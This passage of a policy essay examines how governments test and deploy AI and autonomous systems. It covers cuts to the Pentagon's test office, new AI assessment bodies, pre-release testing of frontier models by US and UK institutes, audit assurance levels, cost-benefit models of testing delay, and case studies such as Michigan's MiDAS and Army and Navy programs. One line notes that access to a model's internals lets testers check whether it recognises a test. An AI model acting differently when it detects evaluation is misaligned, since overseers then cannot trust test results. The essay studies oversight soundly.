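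Long before the memorandum, program managers were already accusing DOT&E of demanding tests that add cost and delay without revealing much. GAO looked into such disputes in 2015. It found serious ones in 42 of several hundred programs, and concluded that DOT&E had valid concerns in all ten cases that GAO examined closely. These findings are evidence against blaming the office for delays across the Pentagon, though they don't prove that every test was worth its cost.

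Involving testers too late may cause some delay. In December 2025 GAO reported that Pentagon policies for major programs and for the faster "middle tier" route mostly did not reflect the practice of involving testers early. A tester who arrives after engineers have settled the design finds faults only when they are expensive to fix, and will then seem to have caused the delay.

The memorandum gave efficiency as the reason for the cuts, but *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said DOT&E's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield, was at least part of the reason. If they are right, the office lost staff partly because it planned to do the oversight Congress created it for.

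The effect on AI systems is hard to measure. One of the abolished directorates covered emerging technologies, but new units for cyber and space recovered faster than most of the office. DOT&E oversees only 15 of about 110 middle-tier programs, so it would probably never review the test plan for the army's image aid if the army bought it through the middle tier. Action officers told GAO that the military services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational tests.

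GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault the smaller office had missed. Much of its evidence on the effects of the smaller staff comes from action officers, who have an interest in a larger one. But the lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because the office was responsible for documenting such faults.

The public can now see less of DOT&E's remaining work. According to the letter, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that congressional leaders are demanding an explanation. DOT&E also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganization had affected testing.

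### The new testing bodies

Congress pushed back in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. The act also orders the creation of several new AI bodies. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, orders further work on testing.

| What the act or memorandum requires | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A team to assess AI models across the Pentagon | June 2026 |
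| A task force on "sandboxes", closed environments for trying out AI | April 2026 |
| A steering committee on the future of AI | 1 April 2026 |
| A computing roadmap that should include an AI test range | 3 September 2026 |
| Standardized test methods for national security AI | 3 October 2026 |
| A Pentagon-wide framework for assessing AI models | June 2027 |

All but the last deadline have passed. The published law and memorandum set out officials' duties but cannot show whether anyone has carried them out. An official should therefore ask for the name of a working team and an example of its results before relying on any of these bodies.

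The assessment team is the new body that matters most for testing. It must assess major AI systems by 2028 and will close by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. The Pentagon's chief AI officer leads the team, and that officer's organization also promotes the use of AI, so the team may have good access and expertise but less independence from the programs it assesses than DOT&E has.

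Of the other two bodies, the sandbox task force is supposed to make experiments and deployment easier, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")*. The steering committee works on policy and forecasts and must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*. Neither is a test office. Lawfare reports that the act also requires the intelligence community to set testing standards for common uses of AI, with stricter ones where the risk is higher.

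In NSPM-11, the White House set a September deadline for a test range plan but made the range itself subject to available funding. Officials also had an October deadline to send the test methods to White House advisers for review before publication "where appropriate", so they could have met it without publishing anything.

The memorandum assigns the test methods to defence and intelligence leaders, whose agencies will also use the AI. These leaders understand the missions best, but they have operational reasons to want a system approved. The memorandum does not require an independent evaluator, although Nguyen and Horowitz describe the government's planned assurance system as including independent evaluation.

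### Outside tests of frontier models

Companies that develop frontier models run most of the tests themselves. Governments have negotiated some access, mainly through CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain.

What these testers can find depends heavily on their access. With only the ordinary product, they can ask questions and record answers. With the safeguards removed, they can measure what the model could do if someone defeated them. Access to the model's internal activity lets them look for signs that it recognizes a test, and company documents let them check how it was trained and the results of earlier tests. Deeper access also creates more opportunities for theft or leaks. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published a matrix that lists types of access to closed models and the risks of each, along with ways to reduce those risks (RUSI, 2026).

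CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency or cover every frontier developer. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the new agreements allow testing before and after release, as well as joint research. The government later took down the announcement, according to CIO Dive.

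President Trump created a second route on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Developers may give the government access to a "covered" model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The order says it does not authorize any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

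The government can therefore learn that a model is dangerous and still have no power under the order to stop its release. It could persuade the developer to wait, or decline to buy the model. Some members of Congress have proposed making such evaluations mandatory.

The White House finalized the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). People briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and does not clearly define a national security risk. Officials from several agencies will conduct the reviews. Companies must keep detailed logs of who uses a model during the review, and the model has to stay in a high-security environment.

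White House staff also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release. This makes the results more relevant, but a developer who learns of a problem in the fourth week has little time to fix the model and have it tested again. Testing an earlier version would leave more time for changes, but those changes could make the first results out of date.

The review is also less useful to buyers because its subject is narrow. Even a thorough test of hacking ability would not show the relief agency whether a chatbot can summarize a damage claim correctly.

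CAISI has had little stability. The Commerce Department hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next left after a few months. The centre has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It no longer publishes its reports on how safely models perform. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

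A test's budget affects what it can find. AISI warned in July that low-budget tests may understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails at a task after an hour of computing may succeed after a week, so an attacker with a larger budget than the tester could be the first to discover that the model can do it.

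In October a White House official said the administration would move three senior CAISI officials to the White House because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this account to the news site The Information. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISI leaders already reported informally to a White House office. Supporters hope the move will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear political staff will soften its findings to please the industry. Because the reports are no longer public, outsiders would find it hard to tell which is happening.

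AISI is better funded and still publishes research, but it too depends on companies' consent. The AI Security Institute says it has tested models since it began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that ministers don't routinely disclose which models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If a company refuses access, the public may not find out unless someone leaks it.

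This apparently happened with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to selected partners on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company gave similar US organizations access but excluded AISI for the first time. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 later in the autumn, but the earlier exclusion showed how easily a developer can skip a voluntary test.

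A month earlier, Narayan had defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A legal duty would stop companies from choosing their testers, but a company that shares its internal findings with a trusted adviser might give a regulator only what the law requires.

### Levels of trust in an audit

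"Independently tested" can describe anything from a week of questions to years of inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much an audit of a frontier developer proves.

Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on information from the company. The paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier developers in general. Level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements. Level 3 goes further in both respects. Level 4 requires continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. Rival governments might need that much confidence to rely on a treaty about AI.

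Access to records and staff would have mattered in Boeing's case. An auditor who relied on the company's original description of MCAS would have assessed software that could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. An auditor who could check that description against flight-test records and interview the test pilots would have had a good chance of finding that the software could move the tail by 2.5 degrees and that a pilot had taken ten seconds to react. To catch deliberate concealment, an auditor might also need records that the company could not alter.

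A 30-day review like the one the executive order allows would probably count as Level 1 at best, because it is short and focuses on one kind of ability. Higher levels need more expert staff and expose more of a company's secrets. A small vendor of image software might not be able to afford a higher-level review, and the relief agency might learn more by spending the same money on inspectors to check the aid's results.

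The levels also rate the audit, not the product. Even if a Level 4 audit established beyond reasonable doubt that a model was unfit for use, someone would still need the authority to keep it out of service.

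## Deployment deadlines, and how they combine with purchasing and thin testing

Even testers with full access and independence need time, and nobody benefits from a system while they test it. The Pentagon has set out to shorten that wait. Its leaders argue that delay could lead to deaths or defeat in war, so anyone judging their deadlines has to weigh that risk against the risk of fielding a faulty system.

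### The Pentagon's case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for fast deployment in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He described military AI as a race that will continue for the foreseeable future, in which the side that learns and updates faster wins. He said commercial models improve so quickly that soldiers using one that is months or years old give up much of the American lead. He concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but did not define alignment.

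Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with vendors for new models to reach users within 30 days of public release. This makes fast deployment possible but does not require every unit to adopt every model. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" includes security authorizations, testing and certification. The board cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons, but it could presumably waive parts of the Pentagon's manual on testing AI, because the manual is a policy.

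Seven "pace-setting projects", including one on AI agents for battle management, are supposed to show how this works. Each has a single leader, reports progress monthly and had six months to give users a first demonstration. The AI office measures how fast the projects deploy, how much people use the results and how they affect missions. Whether an effort keeps its funding will depend largely on its use and its effect on missions. The office does not list error rates as a separate measure, although a measure of mission effect could include them.

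Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). A draft purchasing memo from November 2025, obtained by Breaking Defense (2025), would require every process, board and review to justify its existence by showing how it accelerates delivery. A test that mainly protects soldiers by stopping bad systems would be hard to justify under that standard.

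The Pentagon has good reason to complain about delay. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major weapons programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, up from ten years in a similar count in 2019. Most of these programs build hardware, but software buyers have also faced long waits. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calls the proposed purchasing reforms long overdue. They can also speed up contracting. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon awarded some drone prototype contracts in as little as 110 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under older processes.

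Fielding a system early can also be a way to learn, because soldiers will find problems that no engineer thought to test for. Zach Kramer, a manager at the defence company Anduril, told reporters that his team was releasing a system and improving it in steps rather than waiting for a perfect one, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). Whether early fielding is a good way to find problems depends on what happens when the system fails.

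### What the critics dispute

In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry agreed that many of the barriers were overdue for removal, but objected that waiving a requirement does not supply the people and equipment to do the work behind it. They described shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and evaluation methods. A new engineer can wait most of a year for a security clearance. In a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers, none reported getting a security authorization in under six months.

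On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to test their models. If each vendor released a new model every three months, testers would have to assess 32 models a year, or one every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry report that the testing sandbox, the evaluation team and the governance body that Congress had ordered still did not exist in August.

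The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for the pace-setting projects' first demonstrations and made no public statement about their status. This supports the argument that a deadline cannot create missing capacity, but it doesn't show whether the projects failed, needed more time or held back a system that was not ready. The last of these would be to the Pentagon's credit.

Kane and Chaudhry would speed up some checks by making provisional security approval, backed by continuous monitoring, the default for models that change often. They would keep a separate, independent test of whether the model does what its vendor claims, and would bar any model from a targeting unit until testers had compared it with human analysts. They also argue that good tests speed up adoption, because operators work around systems they don't trust.

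### When a delay pays for itself

A simple model shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose testing delays a launch by t days, and each day of use is worth B. The delay costs t × B. Let p be the chance that the system has a serious fault, d the share of such faults that the test finds, and H the harm a fault would do in use. If the agency fixes every fault it finds at no extra cost, testing pays when:

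p × d × H > t × B

In a hypothetical example, B is 1, H is 500, and the test takes 30 days and finds 80 percent of serious faults. A fault would do as much harm as 500 days of use would do good. If the chance of a fault is 10 percent, the test prevents an expected harm of 0.10 × 0.8 × 500 = 40, while the delay loses 30 in benefits, so the test is worth doing. If the chance is 5 percent, the test prevents an expected harm of 20, and launching at once is better. The two options are equal at 7.5 percent.

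An official can also choose a shorter test. Suppose testers find 60 percent of serious faults in the first week, because they find the easiest ones first. The table shows what each test saves minus what it costs.

| Chance of a serious fault | 7-day test | 30-day test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1 | −22 |
| 5% | +8 | −10 |
| 10% | +23 | +10 |
| 25% | +68 | +70 |

If the chance of a fault is 5 percent, the full test is worse than no test, but a week of testing is better than either. The remaining 23 days of the full test are worth the wait only if that chance is above 23 percent. If a fault would do ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 2.3 percent. The army and the relief agency could therefore buy the same image aid, agree on how likely it is to have a fault, and still be right to test it for different lengths of time.

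The two sides disagree about most of these inputs. Hegseth describes a race, which implies that each day of use is worth a great deal. He is also confident that models are becoming "more robust every day", which implies that serious faults are becoming less likely. Kane and Chaudhry think faults are common, and cite a benchmark on which frontier models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. These figures can't be used as values for p, because a wrong answer on such a test is not the same as a serious fault in a military system. Kane and Chaudhry also think early use is worth less than Hegseth assumes, since operators who distrust the system may ignore it. Neither side puts a value on a day of use or on the harm from a fault, and both values are needed to calculate how long a test should take.

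The harm also depends on how quickly someone can stop it. Suppose a chatbot misdirects supply requests, causing 5 units of harm a day, and staff notice after ten days. H is then only 50, and the 30-day test would be worth running only if the chance of a fault were above 75 percent. Launching early and watching closely would be reasonable. A strike on the wrong building, however, causes its harm at once, and monitoring can at best prevent the next one.

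Because a strike cannot be undone and a delay can be ended on any day, an official has reason to wait when a test will soon provide useful information. But delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if an aircrew dies because a threat warning arrived half an hour late, so the official has to compare the deaths that each choice could cause. The model adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are, but an army gains from faster targeting while civilians near the targets bear much of the risk.

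### Testing earlier instead of testing less

The calculation so far assumes that all testing delays the launch. If testers do 20 of the 30 days' work while developers are still building the system, testing delays the launch by only ten days. The test is then worth running whenever the chance of a fault is above 2.5 percent, instead of 7.5 percent.

GAO recommended this approach in its December 2025 report on weapons testing. It had found that leading companies develop complex products in short, repeated cycles of design, testing and user feedback. They start with a version that has just enough functions to be useful and then improve it. They also test on digital twins, software models that engineers keep consistent with the real product. Pentagon policies for software and urgent purchases came closest to these practices, but those categories account for only a minority of weapons spending.

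GAO examined eight weapons programs and found that officials at nearly half of them had not asked testers for advice when planning the purchase. Air Force testers described cases in which it took an extra year of negotiation to get a contractor's data and models, which the contract could have included if someone had asked earlier. Navy testers said many programs put off testing while they deal with other problems.

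GAO argues that many programs start with assumptions that testing later shows to be optimistic. The Pentagon and the Navy complained that a draft of the report unfairly blamed testing for delays, and GAO clarified that delays have several causes, including technical problems that engineers discover late. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. It rejected one, which would have made the Navy write user feedback into its test plans.

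The GAO report is stronger evidence that the Pentagon tests late than that testing earlier would save a particular amount of time. GAO compared policies and program documents with the practices of successful companies, but did not measure whether Pentagon programs that involved testers early finished sooner.

Early testing is also harder when a commercial model arrives finished. The buyer can still collect labelled photographs, write the scoring software and train reviewers in advance, so that it can test each new model within days. Schmidt and Guertin, who both used to run DOT&E, suggest counting sound laboratory evidence towards the operational test and using AI to generate test cases. They warn that simulation cannot fully replace real trials. For example, an army still has to run a full shift with its reviewers to learn how they cope with the image aid over that time.

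### How the pressures reinforce one another

When a deadline is close, testers will probably still run automated accuracy checks, which can run overnight. They are likely to first drop tests that need new photographs, a full shift of reviewers or a search for unusual failures, because these take longer. These tests are also the most likely to reveal problems the vendor has not already found.

A buyer with little evidence of its own has to rely on the vendor's. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon relies on vendors' benchmarks instead of owning its test methods and equipment. Thin testing therefore makes buyers even more likely to choose by promises and delivery dates. The "any lawful use" clause has the same effect if it favours vendors who stay silent about faults.

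Once the system is in service, past spending makes it harder to withdraw. Suppose the relief agency has spent $10 million on the image aid and discovers that it misses flooded ground floors. A repair would cost $3 million, and the repaired aid would be worth $2 million to the agency. The agency should withdraw the aid, because the repair would cost more than the repaired aid is worth and the $10 million is a sunk cost, meaning money that no decision can recover. People often let sunk costs influence them anyway. The official who withdraws the aid has to explain a $10 million loss immediately, while the official who pays for the repair can hope that it works.

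Some reluctance to withdraw is reasonable. If the agency has dismissed its inspectors, going back to the old method would be expensive and slow, and the official should count that future expense and delay. A deadline can increase both if it leads the agency to give up the old method before it knows that the new one works.

Weak testing can also make further testing look pointless. Suppose an agency loses so many testers that its 30-day test finds only 20 percent of serious faults instead of 80 percent. If the chance of a fault is 10 percent, the test now prevents harm equivalent to 10 days of delay, on average, but still takes 30 days. An official could correctly conclude that the test isn't worth waiting for, and then see no reason to hire more testers. Hegseth had already cut DOT&E's staff before he set the 30-day goal, and officials could now use the same reasoning to argue against restoring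 those positions.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had obtained them by fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the system cost $47 million and ran for nearly two years without active human oversight. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a fault in importing data, so MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

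MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found it wrong 93 percent of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) specified that this rate applied to cases the computer had decided. Government Technology puts the number of residents falsely accused at 20,000 or more, which suggests the review covered at least 21,500 cases, fewer than half of those flagged.

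The error rate for all 53,633 cases was probably lower. By May 2017 the state had reversed about 47.5 percent of the cases it had reviewed that year from another batch of about 28,000, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). At that rate, the whole batch would add about 13,000 wrong findings.

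Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8 percent of appeals. People who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal, so this figure does not give the error rate among those who did not appeal. Many people missed the deadline to appeal because the state had not properly notified them of the accusation. FOX 17 (2016) reports that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

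A very small test would have exposed the problem. If 93 percent of the computer's findings were wrong, a clerk who checked three at random had about a 1 in 2,900 chance of finding all three correct (0.07³ ≈ 0.00034). The clerk would have needed the complete records, since a check against the incomplete data the computer used might have confirmed the mistakes. The check would have taken days at most, so the state could have done it even in a hurry.

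MiDAS fits only part of the pattern. The known causes of its failure are the data fault and the lack of human checks, and there is no clear evidence that a deadline forced the launch or that the state relied on a vendor's claims. The case does show how long withdrawing a system can take. In autumn 2015 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings. In December 2023, ten years after the launch, its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) still described plans to replace an "antiquated" system.

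The $47 million may have made officials reluctant to give up on MiDAS, but they also needed it to keep paying benefits until they could replace it. The state could, however, stop the automatic fraud findings without replacing the whole system. Those findings continued for about 22 months, and about 30 people a day were wrongly accused of fraud.

### The Army's battlefield network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army network that links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and uses AI to help analyse the data. In July 2025, Anduril won a contract of about $100 million for a prototype, and had it working in a field test eight weeks later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

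On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for the prototype's security authorization, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". Any authorized user could potentially see all its applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log what they did. The prototype also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli's description of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

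Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version, and its partner Palantir said nobody had found flaws in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of the process of finding and reducing such risks. Axios visited a later test and reported in *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that the Army now scans and reviews every application before adding it. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically. Most of the evidence that the Army fixed the original flaws comes from the Army and the companies.

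The memo is evidence of haste, but it also supports GAO's case for early testing. Chiulli found the flaws about two months after the contract award, while the network was still a prototype that the Army could change cheaply. However, the memo covered only security.

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes further tests, held monthly from August 2025 to March 2026, and says the Army's own test command wrote detailed evaluations after several of them. At one event the network met 11 of 13 critical objectives, according to The Washington Times (2025). An evaluation from early 2026 found the communications equipment resilient, but noted that the event had not fully stressed it. Later events were to test how the software handles poor connections, which an enemy would try to cause.

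The Army then chose its main supplier before its most demanding test. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after nearly a year of parallel trials, the Army picked Anduril over Lockheed Martin to lead work on the shared data system. That test came in July, when a whole division used NGC2 in the Mojave Desert. Hardware overheated, and soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Axios reports that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the network and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. Senior leaders called the test a success.

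In October the Army awarded Anduril another contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years. The first period covers only $162.8 million, about 9 percent of the maximum, so the Army can still change its mind. It has also rejected some products. It sidelined Lockheed's version, and officials said after the July test that some systems would not go forward, though they did not name them, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

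Sunk cost is therefore more a future risk for NGC2 than an explanation of the Army's actions so far. GAO found in August 2026 that the Army had a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but no detailed schedule or estimate of the total cost. The first division cost more than $1 billion, so equipping 11 at that price would cost more than $11 billion, not counting the corps or upkeep. The Army accepted GAO's recommendations to produce both a schedule and a cost estimate. Without them, officials could spend several billion dollars before they know whether they can afford to finish, and by then many units may have given up their old equipment. One corps began replacing its older network in September.

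Congress considered a way to counter this pressure. In December 2025 a draft of the annual defence act would have withheld half of NGC2's development funds until the Pentagon proved that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025). Such a condition gives the program's managers a reason to produce evidence, but it can also encourage them to choose easy tests.

Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested the network, told Axios that it was "ready but not done". That is a sensible description of software that will keep changing, but an official making a readiness decision would need to know which functions are ready, for which units, and how well they work when an enemy jams the connection.

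### The Navy's drone boats

The US Navy wants fleets of boats that can move in swarms without a person controlling each one. During a test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, and rescuers picked him up. Reuters reported both accidents in August 2025, and a person with direct knowledge told the agency that each involved software failures and human error.

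Both accidents happened in tests, and a collision between two empty boats is an inexpensive way to discover a fault. But the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which made one of the boats in the collision and was producing dozens a month. If a test reveals a fault after three months at that rate, the Navy has at least 72 boats to repair. A software update may fix them all in a day, but a flaw in the steering or sensors would take much longer. That July, Congress also approved almost $5 billion for maritime autonomous systems.

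After the collision, the Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. It also placed the Navy office that bought the boats under review. The paused contract was worth about an eighth of the Pentagon's commitment to BlackSea, but this doesn't prove that the Pentagon spared the larger contract because of sunk costs, since the fault may have been mainly in the software.

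Saronic, which built the other boat in the collision, now has a production contract worth more than $400 million for its 24-foot boat, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026). *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that BlackSea's boat took part in its first live-fire exercise in July 2026. Neither event shows whether the Navy has fixed the faults behind the accidents, because the contract is a purchase decision and the exercise may not have recreated the conditions in which the boats failed.

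For larger drone vessels, the Navy has put testing before production. In late May 2026, it chose seven companies to test prototypes at sea (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing*). Four months later, it ordered 30 vessels from three firms at around $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). That is quick for an order of about $1.2 billion, but companies had to put a working vessel in the water to compete.

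Four months is too short to learn how often a vessel breaks down on a voyage of several months, or how it behaves in every kind of weather and traffic. The sea trials may have been enough to choose between suppliers but not to approve the vessels for long missions near other ships. The Navy can keep those decisions separate if it has more tests planned and is willing to hold back vessels it has already paid for.

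## Release in stages, monitoring and withdrawal

An official who can't get enough evidence before a launch can release the system on a small scale and gather more from early use. This only makes sense if early mistakes do limited harm and somebody notices them in time to stop the system, so staged release suits some high-consequence uses much better than others.

### From shadow running to full use

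The safest stage is shadow running, in which nobody acts on the system's output, as in local validation. To learn whether the image aid makes fewer errors than inspectors, the relief agency needs to revisit only the homes on which the two disagree, because a home that both judged wrongly adds one error to each total. If they disagree on 60 of 1,000 homes and the second visits show that the aid was right about 40, the aid made 20 fewer errors than the inspectors. To estimate each one's total errors, the agency would also have to revisit a sample of the other 940 homes.

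Shadow running can't show how people will use the output, because they never act on it. It also reveals less about systems that act on their own. If driving software runs in the background while a person drives, it may signal to brake earlier than the driver did, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the car had braked then.

In a pilot, people act on the system's output, but only in a few cases and under narrow operating conditions, such as detached houses in one county under clear skies. The pilot's small size limits the harm. If the agency wrongly turns away 6 percent of families, that is six families in a pilot of 100 and 600 in a launch of 10,000.

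Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, expands in similar steps. In July 2026 Waymo announced that its cars would soon drive without a specialist aboard in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and would carry only employees at first. In Houston it spent about six months carrying more than 100,000 people from a waiting list before opening the service to everyone in August.

### When to expand, hold or withdraw

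Before the pilot starts, the agency should write down its rule for expanding it. An ordinary statistical test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, applied after each of five batches of results, has about a 14 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. A manager who is free to choose when to stop can also wait for a good week and expand then.

Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allow for repeated looks at the data. Suppose the agency would accept an error rate of 2 percent but not one of 6 percent. After inspectors have checked n homes and found k errors, it calculates how much better the results fit the higher rate than the lower one:

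score = k × ln(0.06 ÷ 0.02) + (n − k) × ln(0.94 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 1.10k − 0.042(n − k)

Each error raises the score by 1.10 and each correct result lowers it by 0.042. The agency expands the pilot if the score falls to −2.94, withdraws the aid if it reaches +2.94, and otherwise keeps the pilot at its current size. The limit of 2.94, which is ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), keeps the chance of withdrawing an aid with a 2 percent error rate at about 5 percent, and does the same for the chance of expanding one with a 6 percent error rate.

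| Homes checked | Expand | Hold | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0–1 errors | 2–6 | 7 or more |
| 200 | 0–4 errors | 5–9 | 10 or more |
| 300 | 0–8 errors | 9–13 | 14 or more |

If inspectors find three errors in the first 100 homes, the agency delays expanding use of the aid. If they find only one more in the next 100, it expands. For an aid with a 2 percent error rate, an agency that updates the score after every home would need about 140 homes on average to reach a decision. A fixed-size test with the same risks of a wrong decision would need about 240.

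The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the agency needs more homes if most come from the same few streets. It also counts every error equally, so a separate rule should stop the pilot after a single error of the worst kind, such as one that leads to a death, until someone has investigated. The agency should also set a maximum length for the pilot, because an aid with an error rate of around 4 percent could stay on hold for a long time. The count should restart with each new set of conditions, since good results for detached houses in clear weather are weak evidence about blocks of flats after a flood.

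### What learning from use requires

A rule for stopping a staged release needs outcomes that become known soon. If an agency uses an AI system to decide 100 cases a day and learns each outcome after 30 days, it will have decided 3,000 cases before the first result arrives. The rule also needs reversible errors, a baseline for comparison, a named person who must act on the figures, and a fallback that still works.

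Unnoticed errors also weaken the evidence. If staff find no errors in n cases, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n when they notice every error, but about 3 ÷ (n × r) when they notice only a share r of errors. With 3,000 cases and one error in ten noticed, the limit is 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

| Use | When the outcome becomes known | Can someone undo an error? | Fallback |
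|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane forecast | Within days | A later forecast can often correct it in time | Other models and human forecasters |
| Robotaxi | At once for a crash; a traffic violation may go unrecorded | Not an injury | Park the cars |
| Fraud finding on a benefit claim | After an appeal or audit, perhaps years later | Partly, by repaying the money | Caseworkers, if the agency has kept them |
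| AI-drafted medical note | Perhaps never | Often, if someone finds it before treatment | Staff write the note |
| Military target | Perhaps never | No | Analysts, if the army has kept them |

Targeting meets the fewest of these conditions. After a strike, an army may have only an image of a destroyed building, which looks much the same whether or not the building was a legitimate target. It may then record a mistake as a success, making the system seem more accurate than it is. The Minab strike was impossible to overlook because it killed so many children, but a mistaken strike on one family in a remote house might never be discovered. An army could estimate its error rate more accurately by investigating a random sample of its strikes, but it would still learn of each error only after killing someone.

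In some uses, a single failure could be catastrophic. If a warning system wrongly reports a missile attack and a government retaliates, officials will not have the chance to collect more cases. They have to get their evidence about such systems from exercises and shadow running, or not deploy the systems.

### Hurricane forecasting

Hurricane forecasting meets nearly all the conditions. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center compare forecasts with what each storm did and publish the scores every year (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025, *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*). Forecasts don't change a storm's path, so the center can score a model even on storms for which nobody used its forecast.

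*How AI speed and human insight make hurricane forecasts more accurate* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the center worked with Google DeepMind in 2025 to deploy its AI model experimentally. TechSpot reports preliminary calculations by the University of Miami scientist Brian McNoldy, in which the model's five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US physics-based model.

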